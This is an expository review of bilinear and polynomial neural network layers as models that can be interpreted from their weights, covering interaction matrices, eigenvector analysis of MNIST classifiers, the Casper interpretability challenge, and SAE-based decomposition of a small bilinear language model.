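# Polynomial and bilinear architectures as interpretable models of neural network representations

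## What polynomial and bilinear layers are and why they can be read from their weights

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that computes its outputs by multiplying pairs of weighted sums of its inputs. It is one kind of polynomial layer, where each output is a sum of terms and each term multiplies some of the inputs. Most networks in use instead pass their weighted sums through a nonlinear function that is hard to analyze algebraically. Polynomial layers interest researchers who want to know what a network has learned, because linear algebra applies to these layers exactly. This lets them use weight-based analysis, which means drawing some conclusions from the network's parameters alone, without running it on any data.

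A neural network takes an image or a piece of text as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. For a given input, the list at each layer is called the activation at that layer, or the network's representation of the input. The simplest layer applies a linear map, which multiplies the activation x by a matrix W of learned numbers, called weights, so that each output is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. Adding a constant vector, called the bias, makes the map affine.

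Any sequence of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map, since W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, so neural networks put nonlinear functions between them. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) consists of a linear map, a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and a second linear map. The coordinates in the middle are its neurons. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

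Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what procedures a trained network carries out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, under which someone understands a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. The usual method is to break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, but ReLU makes even the first step difficult.

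### Why the weights of a ReLU network are hard to read

Take an MLP with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Every weight is +1 or −1, and all of them are in plain view. Yet the effect of x₂ on the output depends on where the input lies:

- If x₁ is larger than both x₂ and −x₂, both neurons are on and y = 2x₁. Changing x₂ a little does nothing.
- If x₂ is larger than both x₁ and −x₁, only the left neuron is on and y = x₁ + x₂. Raising x₂ raises the output.
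- If −x₂ is larger than both x₁ and −x₁, only the right neuron is on and y = x₁ − x₂. Raising x₂ lowers the output.
- If −x₁ is larger than both x₂ and −x₂, both neurons are off and y = 0.

So one set of weights yields four linear maps, and the input determines which one applies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same thing for two neurons and calls the regions polytopes. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) gives the general formula for a ReLU layer, D(x)(Wx + b), where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. When D is fixed, the layer is affine, so all of the nonlinearity comes from how D changes with x.

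The weights of a single first-layer neuron directly give its boundary, which is the set of inputs where its weighted sum equals zero. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations across neurons. For a network with p inputs, L layers and n neurons in its widest layer, Cheng and colleagues cite an upper bound on the number of regions of order n to the power pL, and they note that a trained network may produce a nearly unique on/off pattern for each input. A list of every region with its affine map would describe the network perfectly but would be too long to use.

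### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most researchers have responded by studying activations instead of weights. Their working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature could be, for example, that the text is in French or that it is about the Golden Gate Bridge. The further an activation extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present.

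In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong version, that all features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and numbers on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate many features well. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is hard to refute because no single failure counts against it.

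A layer with d neurons has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more than d features by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this with a small network that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on its neighbour's direction. This does little damage when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

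Until recently, researchers could only guess how many features a layer can store this way. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to store all the features as directions and read each one back with a linear map, up to a small error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The theorem doesn't establish how many features trained networks actually store.

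A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual tool for finding overlapping directions, is a small network that rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary. A penalty or constraint keeps only a few entries active at a time. The entries, with the values they take on an input, are the SAE's latents, and many of them look interpretable. But the rebuilt activation loses some of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the output of an SAE with 16 million latents back into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

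Another of their objections matters more here. An SAE decomposes the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, not the mechanism itself. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that such methods identify which features are present but do not explain how the network forms them. That explanation has to come from the weights, and ReLU makes it hard to extract.

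### The bilinear layer

One way out is to change the layer. The starting point is the gated linear unit (GLU), which Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016 and which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions inside a transformer. It computes

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

Here W and V are two weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and P is a last linear map, the output projection. The σ branch works as a gate that scales the other branch up or down. Leaving out σ gives the bilinear layer, an idea that Dauphin and colleagues credit to Mnih and Hinton in 2007:

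g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), with output y = P g(x)

The layer is called bilinear because its output would be linear in each input if its two factors received different inputs. Both receive the same x, so the output is quadratic in x, and doubling x quadruples it. In Shazeer's tests, language models with bilinear layers performed nearly as well as those with the best gated layers.

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) compares bilinear layers with ReLU layers. Both take a linear map of x and multiply it, coordinate by coordinate, by a second vector m(x). In a ReLU layer, m(x) is a vector of zeros and ones that marks which neurons are on, and it jumps when x crosses a boundary where a neuron switches on or off. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Wx, which is linear in x.

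The algebra that follows from this is short. Write W_a and V_a for row a of each matrix, treated as column vectors. Neuron a computes

g(x)_a = (W_a · x)(V_a · x) = x^T (W_a V_a^T) x

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix W_a V_a^T is W_ai V_aj, the weight that neuron a gives to the product x_i x_j. The output projection P takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so output k of the layer is x^T Q_k x, where Q_k = Σ_a P_ka W_a V_a^T.

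The matrix Q contains redundant information because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, so only the sum of the two corresponding entries affects the output. Q is the sum of a symmetric part ½(Q + Q^T) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Q^T), for which A^T = −A. Because x^T A x is a number, it equals its transpose, x^T A^T x, which is −x^T A x. It must therefore be zero for every input x, so only the symmetric part affects the output. This part is called the interaction matrix of that output, and Q will refer to it from here on. Stacking the interaction matrices of all outputs gives a three-way array called the bilinear tensor.

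Symmetrising also makes the description unique, so two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. Swapping W and V, or doubling W and halving V, changes the stored weights but not the function or its symmetric tensor. The tensor stays the same because its entries are the coefficients of the polynomial the layer computes (halved for products of two different inputs). According to Tarasov and colleagues, a gated layer that keeps its nonlinear function has no such tensor form.

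The tensor can be very large. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B, where activations have 4,096 coordinates, Tarasov and colleagues count about 69 billion entries per layer, compared with about 176 million weights in the three matrices that generate them. But researchers don't have to write the tensor out. To study one direction u in the output space, such as the score for one class or the difference between two scores, they can add up the interaction matrices, weighted by the coordinates of u, to get a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

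So far every term has been a product of exactly two inputs, which is a real restriction. A layer of this kind gives the same output for x and for −x, and it has no way to set a threshold. Biases repair both defects, and the algebra can absorb them. Append a constant 1 to the input, so that x' = (x, 1), and append the bias vectors b and c as an extra column to W and V. Neuron a then computes

(W_a · x + b_a)(V_a · x + c_a) = (W_a · x)(V_a · x) + c_a (W_a · x) + b_a (V_a · x) + b_a c_a

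This has a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. In terms of x' it is purely quadratic, with an interaction matrix that is one row and one column larger. The new row and column hold the linear terms, and the entry where they meet holds the constant. The same trick lets a stack of layers produce terms of several degrees, where the degree of a term is the number of input coordinates it multiplies. Pearce and colleagues mostly trained without biases, having found that this did not hurt performance.

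### Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix

An interaction matrix with millions of entries is exact, and still not something a person can read. Symmetry helps here too. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A standard result, the spectral theorem, says that every symmetric matrix of real numbers has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. If v_i are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ_i their eigenvalues, then

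x^T Q x = sum over i of λ_i (v_i · x)²

The sum of pairwise products is now a sum of separate squares. Each term is the square of the input's component along one eigenvector, multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue. The term raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because no term involves two eigenvectors, their contributions can be studied separately and then added.

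The smallest interesting example is an output that computes the product x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvalues are therefore +½ and −½, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

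With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to 3, the product of the inputs. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the output is their logical AND. For (1, 1), the positive term is 1 and the negative term is 0. For (1, 0), the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel.

The example also shows how eigenvectors can mislead. Each of the two eigenvectors mixes x₁ and x₂, and the AND only appears when one looks at the pair together. This happens whenever a single neuron multiplies two different quantities. The neuron's symmetrised matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(W_a · V_a ± ‖W_a‖‖V_a‖), and the corresponding eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of W_a and V_a after both are scaled to length 1.

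Researchers hope that Q is close to low rank, with a few eigenvalues large in magnitude and the rest near zero. Keeping only the largest ones then gives the best approximation to Q of any matrix of the same rank. The approximation still needs to be checked on data, because dropping a direction with a small eigenvalue can noticeably change the output if the network's real inputs extend far along that direction.

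Pearce and colleagues point out two further limits. Eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, while features in superposition are not, so an eigenvector may not correspond to a single feature. They expect the mismatch to be worst when many eigenvalues are large. The method also needs an output direction u. In a classifier, each class score provides one. The layers deep inside a language model have no such ready-made directions, so the team took them from SAEs, which makes the analysis depend on a dataset again, as weight-based analysis was meant to avoid. Without any directions, one can still decompose the whole tensor by flattening its two input axes into one and applying a singular value decomposition, the counterpart of eigendecomposition for matrices that are not symmetric.

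### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey started this line of research with a 2023 note that contains no experiments. He proved some of its claims and only hoped for others. He derived the bilinear tensor from the two weight matrices and used it to show how features interact. Suppose the input is a sum of features, each a direction d_i with strength a_i. The output is then a sum over pairs of features, in which the pair (i, j) contributes a_i a_j times a vector that the weights alone determine. A third feature therefore cannot change what two others contribute together, as it can in a ReLU layer, where it may push a neuron across its threshold.

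He also wrote out a complete one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP as a single expression. Elhage and colleagues had done this in 2021 for transformers without MLPs, leaving MLPs out because of their nonlinear function. The bilinear MLP's part of the expression splits into four kinds of term, depending on whether each of its two factors receives a word directly or through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. The expression is exact, but it is not a polynomial in the input, because the attention patterns still pass through a nonlinear function, the softmax. The full computation can therefore be read from the weights only once the attention patterns are known.

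If a model stores exponentially many features in superposition, nobody can list and label them all. Sharkey hoped that one could instead understand how a layer builds its features from a smaller set of simpler ones. He borrowed an analogy from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which a programmer can understand a program from its code without looking at every possible run. Sharkey called this part of the note "more speculative" and left it to later experiments.

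The worry behind this proposal is more serious than it was in 2023, because the theorem of Garg and colleagues shows that storage on that scale is possible. It is less clear whether pairwise structure resolves the worry. A layer with 10,000 input features has about 50 million pairs for each output, and reading 50 million coefficients is no easier than reading a long list of features. The proposal helps only if trained layers use few of those pairs strongly, or if their interaction matrices have low rank. The algebra guarantees neither, so both have to be checked in trained networks.

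### Replacing layers and describing networks

Researchers have since used polynomials in two ways that require different evidence. One is replacement, which means training a new network built from bilinear layers and analysing it instead of an existing one. The interaction matrices then describe the network's layers exactly, without any fitting. Tarasov and colleagues note that gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default in deployed language models, and conclude that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch, though Pearce and colleagues also experimented with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. To justify replacement, researchers have to show that the new network is good enough to be worth having and that people can understand its exact description.

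The other use of polynomials is to model an existing network or its activations without changing the network, including its ReLUs. For instance, a researcher can fit a polynomial to a trained layer, or add products of latents to an SAE, which otherwise only sums its dictionary entries. Linear algebra still decomposes the polynomial exactly, but the findings hold for the original network only as far as the polynomial matches it, including on inputs unlike those used for the fit.

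## An image classifier with one bilinear layer

Replacement is easiest to try on image classifiers, because each class score supplies an output direction and people can look at the results. Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. They then turned the weights into images, many of which look like digits or parts of digits. It is less clear how much this resemblance reveals about how the network classifies.

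### From a digit to its eigenvectors

An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives a vector p of 784 brightness values. Three steps turn it into a prediction:

- An embedding matrix E converts the pixels into an activation x = Ep with 512 coordinates.
- A bilinear layer computes 512 neurons, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).
- A final matrix, the head, takes ten weighted sums of the neurons. These are the scores for the ten digits, and the highest score wins.

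To see how the network scores an image as a 5, take the head's row of weights for that digit and call it u. This is the output direction. Adding up the neurons' matrices, weighted by u, gives the interaction matrix Q for 5, which has 512 rows and 512 columns. It has 512 eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i, but these live in the space of activations, where nobody can look at them. The embedding links them to pixels, since v_i · x = v_i · (Ep) = (E^T v_i) · p. The vector f_i = E^T v_i has one number for each pixel, so it can serve as an image, with blue for positive numbers and red for negative ones. The score is then

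score for 5 = Σ_i λ_i (f_i · p)²

This decomposition is exact because the network has no biases and no nonlinear function apart from the multiplication. The same steps work for the other nine digits, so the whole classifier is equivalent to 5,120 images, each with an eigenvalue that determines how strongly it raises or lowers a digit's score.

### Why a pattern and its negative count the same

Because the formula squares f · p, the sign of f · p has no effect. For a strip of four pixels, suppose an eigenvector image is f = (1, 1, −1, −1), blue on the left and red on the right. Ink on only the two left pixels gives f · p = 2, and ink on only the two right pixels gives f · p = −2, so the square is 4 in both cases. With ink on all four pixels, the two halves cancel and the square is 0.

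An input therefore produces a large term if it overlaps strongly with the blue region or the red region, but not both. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Which region is blue and which is red is arbitrary, since f and −f give the same square.

Squaring makes an eigenvector a natural edge detector. A boundary between ink and blank space produces a large squared response whichever side the ink is on, while an evenly filled area produces a small one. The top eigenvectors for Fashion-MNIST mostly detect edges that distinguish one garment from another, such as those along the gap between trouser legs.

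It also lets one eigenvector detect two different patterns. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found eigenvectors for the digit 1 whose blue and red regions matched 1s written at different slants. These two patterns are closely related, but the algebra doesn't require them to be.

### What the eigenvectors look like

For the digit 5, the largest positive eigenvalues are about 0.14 and 0.11. Their eigenvectors both respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different positions, and the next two eigenvectors respond to the bottom. The most negative eigenvalues, −0.18 and −0.16, are larger in magnitude. Pearce and colleagues find the negative eigenvectors less intuitive, but these generally correspond to signs that the digit is something else, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.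 For the digit 4, the most negative eigenvector marks a pattern that would turn the 4 into a 9. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) reports similar prototypes, strokes and negative patterns in a deeper classifier.

The terms of the sum can directly explain individual predictions, and the negative eigenvectors matter here too. In one example, a badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions to the scores for 5, 6 and 8. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than those for 6 and 8. In another example, the network mistook a 2 for a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to more curved and slanted strokes.

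Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. The team kept only the few largest for each digit and measured accuracy again, in networks with between 30 and 1,000 dimensions. A few eigenvectors were enough to recover nearly all the accuracy at every size.

The exact loss of accuracy is less certain. Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowers accuracy by 0.01 per cent, which is one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. But the axis of their plot goes no lower than 0.1 per cent, so the plot cannot show a loss that small. They may have meant the fraction 0.01, which is 1 per cent. That would fit the workshop paper, where they kept ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1 per cent. Either figure supports the conclusion that few eigenvectors matter.

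The eigenvectors are also fairly stable. When the team trained networks of the same size from different random starting points, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random vectors with 784 coordinates would typically score about 0.04 in magnitude, though digit-like images overlap more than random vectors do because they all have their ink near the centre. Even so, 0.8 to 0.9 is strong evidence that the top eigenvector reflects the task and not an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence about eigenvectors further down, because when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors into mixtures of each other.

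### Noise, clean images and overfitting

Training affects how clean these images look. Pearce and colleagues added random Gaussian noise of varying strength to the input images during training. Without noise, the top eigenvectors had large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. The network had overfitted, learning accidental details of its training images. With more noise, these weights faded and the eigenvectors looked more like digits.

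Adding noise barely changed accuracy on test images, which was 97.6 per cent without noise, 98.1 per cent at the best settings and 97.2 per cent with the strongest noise. The 97.6 per cent alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem, but the eigenvectors made it visible. This may be the most practical result of the image experiments, because it doesn't require interpreting every eigenvector, only noticing large weights where there should be none.

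Other common remedies did not help. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not stop the overfitting even at high rates. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smoothed the stray patches without removing them, and it raised the rank by producing several copies of the same pattern at different positions.

The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects rank. The main text says that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum. An appendix measures the effective number of eigenvalues with the ratio (Σ|λ_i|)² / Σλ_i², which equals 10 if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, reduced it. The measurement deserves more trust than the remark in the main text. Noise makes each image cleaner, which is easy to confuse with the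 effect of weight decay, which leaves fewer images to look at. The plot's scale runs up to 180 effective eigenvalues, so the short spectra described above depend partly on the training settings.

In the workshop paper, training with both noise and weight decay gave the same accuracy as training with neither, but much cleaner eigenvectors. Networks can evidently perform equally well with weights that are far harder to interpret, so the images are limited evidence about networks trained in other ways. This does not count against replacement, because researchers using that approach can train a network to be easy to read.

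### A test with a known answer

A digit-shaped image is hard to check as an interpretation because nobody knows in advance what a digit classifier should contain. A better test uses a network trained on a rule that someone has written down. In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, labelled MNIST images with a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels and challenged others to recover the rule from the network.

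Casper later explained the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He had picked one image of a 1 and measured each image's L1 distance from it (the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values). He gave the label 1 to images at a small or large distance and 0 to those at a medium distance.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, decoded Casper's own network. They found that 48 of the 200 neurons in its second-to-last layer responded to the chosen 1, 31 responded to its photographic negative and 121 did nothing useful. To test this account, they disabled the 31 neurons, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images that resembled the negative and hardly changed it on images that resembled the 1. They also replaced neurons' activations with those from other images wherever their account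 implied that this would make no difference, and 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same.

Pearce and colleagues trained a new bilinear network on the same task and decomposed that instead of Casper's network. They say that their method does not work on the architecture of Casper's network. The new network has two outputs, True and False, and only the difference between them affects the prediction. The team therefore decomposed the difference between the two outputs' interaction matrices, a use of the method that *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) also describes.

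The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, while the next positive one was 0.02 and the most negative was −0.04. The image of the top eigenvector shows the chosen 1 in one colour and its surroundings in the other. This eigenvector alone is enough to do the task. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seem to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared when the team regularised the network more strongly.

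A short calculation shows why one square is enough. Let t be the chosen image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that each pixel of the input p is either 0 or 1, which is roughly true of MNIST. Then |p − t| = t + p(1 − 2t) at each pixel, and summing over all pixels gives

L1 distance = (sum of the pixels of t) − 2s, where s = p · (t − ½)

The distance depends on the input only through s, the quantity that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found by trial and error. The distance is small or large when s is far from some middle value c, so that (s − c)² exceeds a threshold. A bilinear layer can compute this square of a single weighted sum exactly if it has biases to supply c and the threshold. In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution, c is well away from zero, so s² alone would not work. This fits Pearce and colleagues' finding that biases helped greatly on this task, unlike in their other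 experiments.

The method passed, but the task suits it unusually well. In the method's favour, Casper wrote the rule without bilinear layers in mind. However, the solution was public before Pearce and colleagues began, so they knew what to look for. Casper had also given a picture of the 1 as a hint, which he regrets because it let one person find the rule just by playing with the network. Pearce and colleagues stress that the decomposition needs neither this picture nor the dataset. That is true, but training the bilinear network required images labelled by the rule.

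The eigenvector shows which image serves as the template and that both resemblance to it and the opposite count, but not which measure of resemblance Casper used. Pearce and colleagues say the rule uses cosine similarity, while Casper's own account uses L1 distance.

### Changing predictions with masks computed from the weights

If the eigenvectors control the scores, someone who knows them should be able to change a prediction without running the network. Pearce and colleagues did this with masks, which are fixed patterns added to an input image. They used a pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, to compute a mask that overlaps with one eigenvector and is perpendicular to the others in a chosen set. Using the eigenvector itself as the mask would affect several scores at once, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Adding the computed mask m changes the target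 eigenvector's term from λ(f · p)² to λ(f · p + f · m)² and leaves the terms of the others in the set unchanged.

One mask came from an eigenvector for the digit 3 that looks like a 3, although the mask itself does not. Masks of this kind reduced accuracy significantly more than copies with their pixels shuffled, and more often caused the network to misclassify images as the intended digit. This happened even in a network trained with noise. For a network trained without noise, the team built a mask that exploited the overfitting revealed by the eigenvectors. It changed only pixels near the border that contain ink in fewer than 1 per cent of images.

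Pearce and colleagues take the masks as evidence that the eigenvectors are causally important. Part of that follows from the formula, since increasing f · p must change its term. But the formula does not guarantee that the prediction will change, because the mask also affects the terms of eigenvectors outside the chosen set, including negative ones that might cancel its effect. The experiment shows that they often don't cancel it.

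But a feature that can change a prediction may play little part in ordinary predictions. The pixels in the border mask are almost always blank, so they contribute next to nothing when the network classifies a normal digit, yet ink there can change the answer. To find out which eigenvectors the network relies on for normal digits, researchers have to remove some and see whether accuracy falls. The truncation experiment did this for the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues as a group. It supports the claim that the few with large eigenvalues together account for nearly all of the accuracy, but it doesn't establish a separate role for each.

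### When there is no output direction

All of this starts from a known output direction, such as the score for 5. For cases without one, Pearce and colleagues decompose the whole flattened tensor, a method called higher-order singular value decomposition. In the digit classifier, the flattened tensor is a matrix with 10 rows and 512² = 262,144 columns, which the method splits into a sum:

B = Σ_i σ_i (u_i ⊗ q_i)

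Here u_i is an output direction, a mixture of the ten scores, and q_i is the corresponding interaction matrix, flattened into a vector. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of u_i is multiplied by every entry of q_i. The singular value σ_i measures the size of the term. Reshaped into a 512 by 512 matrix, each q_i is symmetric and has its own eigenvectors. The decomposition therefore finds the output directions as well as the input patterns.

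On MNIST, the largest term (σ = 0.63) roughly sets 1, 4 and 7, which all have a strong vertical stroke, against digits where a horizontal stroke stands out, mainly 5. The next (σ = 0.56) separates digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Several digits share these features, so analyzing one digit at a time would spread them across ten lists of eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues did not find the shared features much easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for single digits, and one digit dominated some directions. They expect the method to be more useful for networks with many more outputs, although it would also require more computation.

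As with eigenvectors, the output directions u_i must be perpendicular to one another, and a large coefficient does not necessarily mean a large effect on real images.

### Does a digit-shaped eigenvector reveal the mechanism?

The network may rely on several eigenvectors together to recognise a digit, so a top eigenvector that resembles a 3 does not show that the network compares images with a stored picture of a 3. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images with the strongest response to the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector for the same digit responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, and they expect it to cancel the response to 4s. Neither eigenvector detects 1s by itself. They also ordered some of the paper's eigenvectors by average activation on data, which they acknowledge favours those that resemble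 complete digits.

A single digit's score is a slightly arbitrary thing to explain, because predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same quadratic function to all ten scores would change their interaction matrices and eigenvectors without changing any prediction. To learn why the network prefers 5 to 6, it is safer to decompose the difference between the two scores, as the team did with True and False.

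A deeper problem is that eigenvectors are perpendicular even when the patterns in the task are not. Suppose that a score really did depend on two overlapping strokes a and b, each of length 1, with a · b = 0.6:

score = (a · x)² + (b · x)²

The eigenvectors of this matrix point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither eigenvector shows a single stroke. The top eigenvector overlays both strokes and resembles a prototype of the digit. The other shows where the strokes differ and resembles an edge detector. A digit-shaped top eigenvector is therefore to be expected whether the network matches whole digits or separate strokes.

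Both descriptions compute the same score for every input, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one. Such a function can be written as a sum of squares in infinitely many ways, and the eigenvectors are the one set that is perpendicular in the chosen coordinates. Pearce and colleagues decompose Q in the space of activations and then convert the eigenvectors to pixels, where they are generally no longer perpendicular. Decomposing the pixel matrix E^T Q E instead would be equally valid, and would give a different set of images with the same total.

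An eigenvector can also combine unrelated patterns. Pearce and colleagues imagine a version of MNIST in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the image. If a and b are patterns from different quarters, at least one of a · p and b · p would be zero for every image p, so (a · p + b · p)² would equal (a · p)² + (b · p)². The network could then merge the two patterns into one eigenvector without changing its output. They expect this to be common in language models, where any one text contains few of the possible words.

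Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty earlier. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) analysed quadratic models of cells in the visual cortex through their eigenvectors, and added an algorithm to find the images that most excite or inhibit a cell. Another method, spike-triggered covariance, yields perpendicular filters that describe which images affect a cell. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* argues that these filters should be treated as coordinates for a space of relevant images, not as individual parts of the cell's machinery. For one cell, the study found 47 overlapping, localised filters within that space and proposed them as a more plausible description of the cell's actual inputs.

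The same reading applies to the digit classifier. The truncation results support the claim that a few top eigenvectors identify a small space of patterns that determines nearly all of a digit's score, but the individual images are only one way to describe that space. This weakness could not show up in Casper's task, because a matrix with a single dominant eigenvalue allows almost no alternative descriptions. For matrices with several large eigenvalues, Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the bilinear tensor. The patterns would no longer have to be perpendicular, but researchers would need some other reason to prefer one set of patterns to another.

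## A small language model and a maze-playing agent

Most layers of larger networks have no labelled outputs like the scores for the ten digits. A middle layer of a language model, for instance, passes several hundred unlabelled numbers to later layers, so the analyst has to choose which output directions to explain.

Pearce and colleagues took their directions for language models first from the vocabulary and later from sparse autoencoders. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) took the directions for a maze-playing agent from a classifier they had trained to detect a piece of cheese. The decomposition is as exact as in the digit classifier, so most of the doubts are about the directions.

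### Directions from the vocabulary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token that might come next. If the model has only one layer, its MLP's output feeds directly into these scores, so each token has a direction, as each digit did. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

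Decomposing the score for "swim" gave eigenvectors that picked up grammatical patterns that suit any verb. The researchers therefore subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", from the direction for "swim" and decomposed the difference. One of the new eigenvectors responded to stories about aquatic animals. Another, with a negative eigenvalue, responded to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

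Most of these eigenvectors seemed to have a single meaning, but the strongest positive one responded both to the words "love to", which a verb can follow, and to people putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit". The strongest negative eigenvector unexpectedly lowered the score for "swim" in texts full of words related to swimming. The team guesses that it cancels cruder predictions from elsewhere in the model, so that the MLP can replace them with predictions that use more of the context.

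In a model this small, individual entries of the interaction matrices are informative too. An entry can pair the current token with an earlier one that attention has brought forward. In one part of the attention mechanism, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

### Rewriting the tensor between two dictionaries

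In a deeper model, an MLP's output passes through further layers before it reaches the scores, so the vocabulary no longer provides reliable directions. For their main paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a 6-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, then trained SAEs on the activations entering and leaving its MLPs. The activations have 512 coordinates, and each SAE has 2,048 latents. For each input, the SAE keeps the 30 largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

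An SAE has two vectors for each latent. The encoder vector e measures how active the latent is, and the decoder vector f is what the latent adds to the rebuilt activation. The bilinear tensor B connects the two dictionaries in three steps:

- The input SAE approximates the activation x as a sum of decoder vectors, Σ_b z_b f_b, where z_b is the value of input latent b.
- The layer turns x into an output y, whose coordinate i is Σ_jk B_ijk x_j x_k.
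- The output SAE measures its latent a as e_a · y, and keeps that value if it is among the 30 largest.

Substituting the first expression into the other two gives

e_a · y ≈ Σ_bc B̃_abc z_b z_c, where B̃_abc = Σ_ijk e_ai B_ijk f_bj f_ck

B̃_abc measures how strongly input latents b and c together drive output latent a. Computing it doesn't require running the model. Each output latent has about 2.1 million distinct pairs of input latents, counting each latent's pair with itself. But only 30 input latents are active at a time, so at most 465 pairs contribute on any given input. This sparsity makes it feasible to explain a single prediction, though the full list of interactions is still far too long to read.

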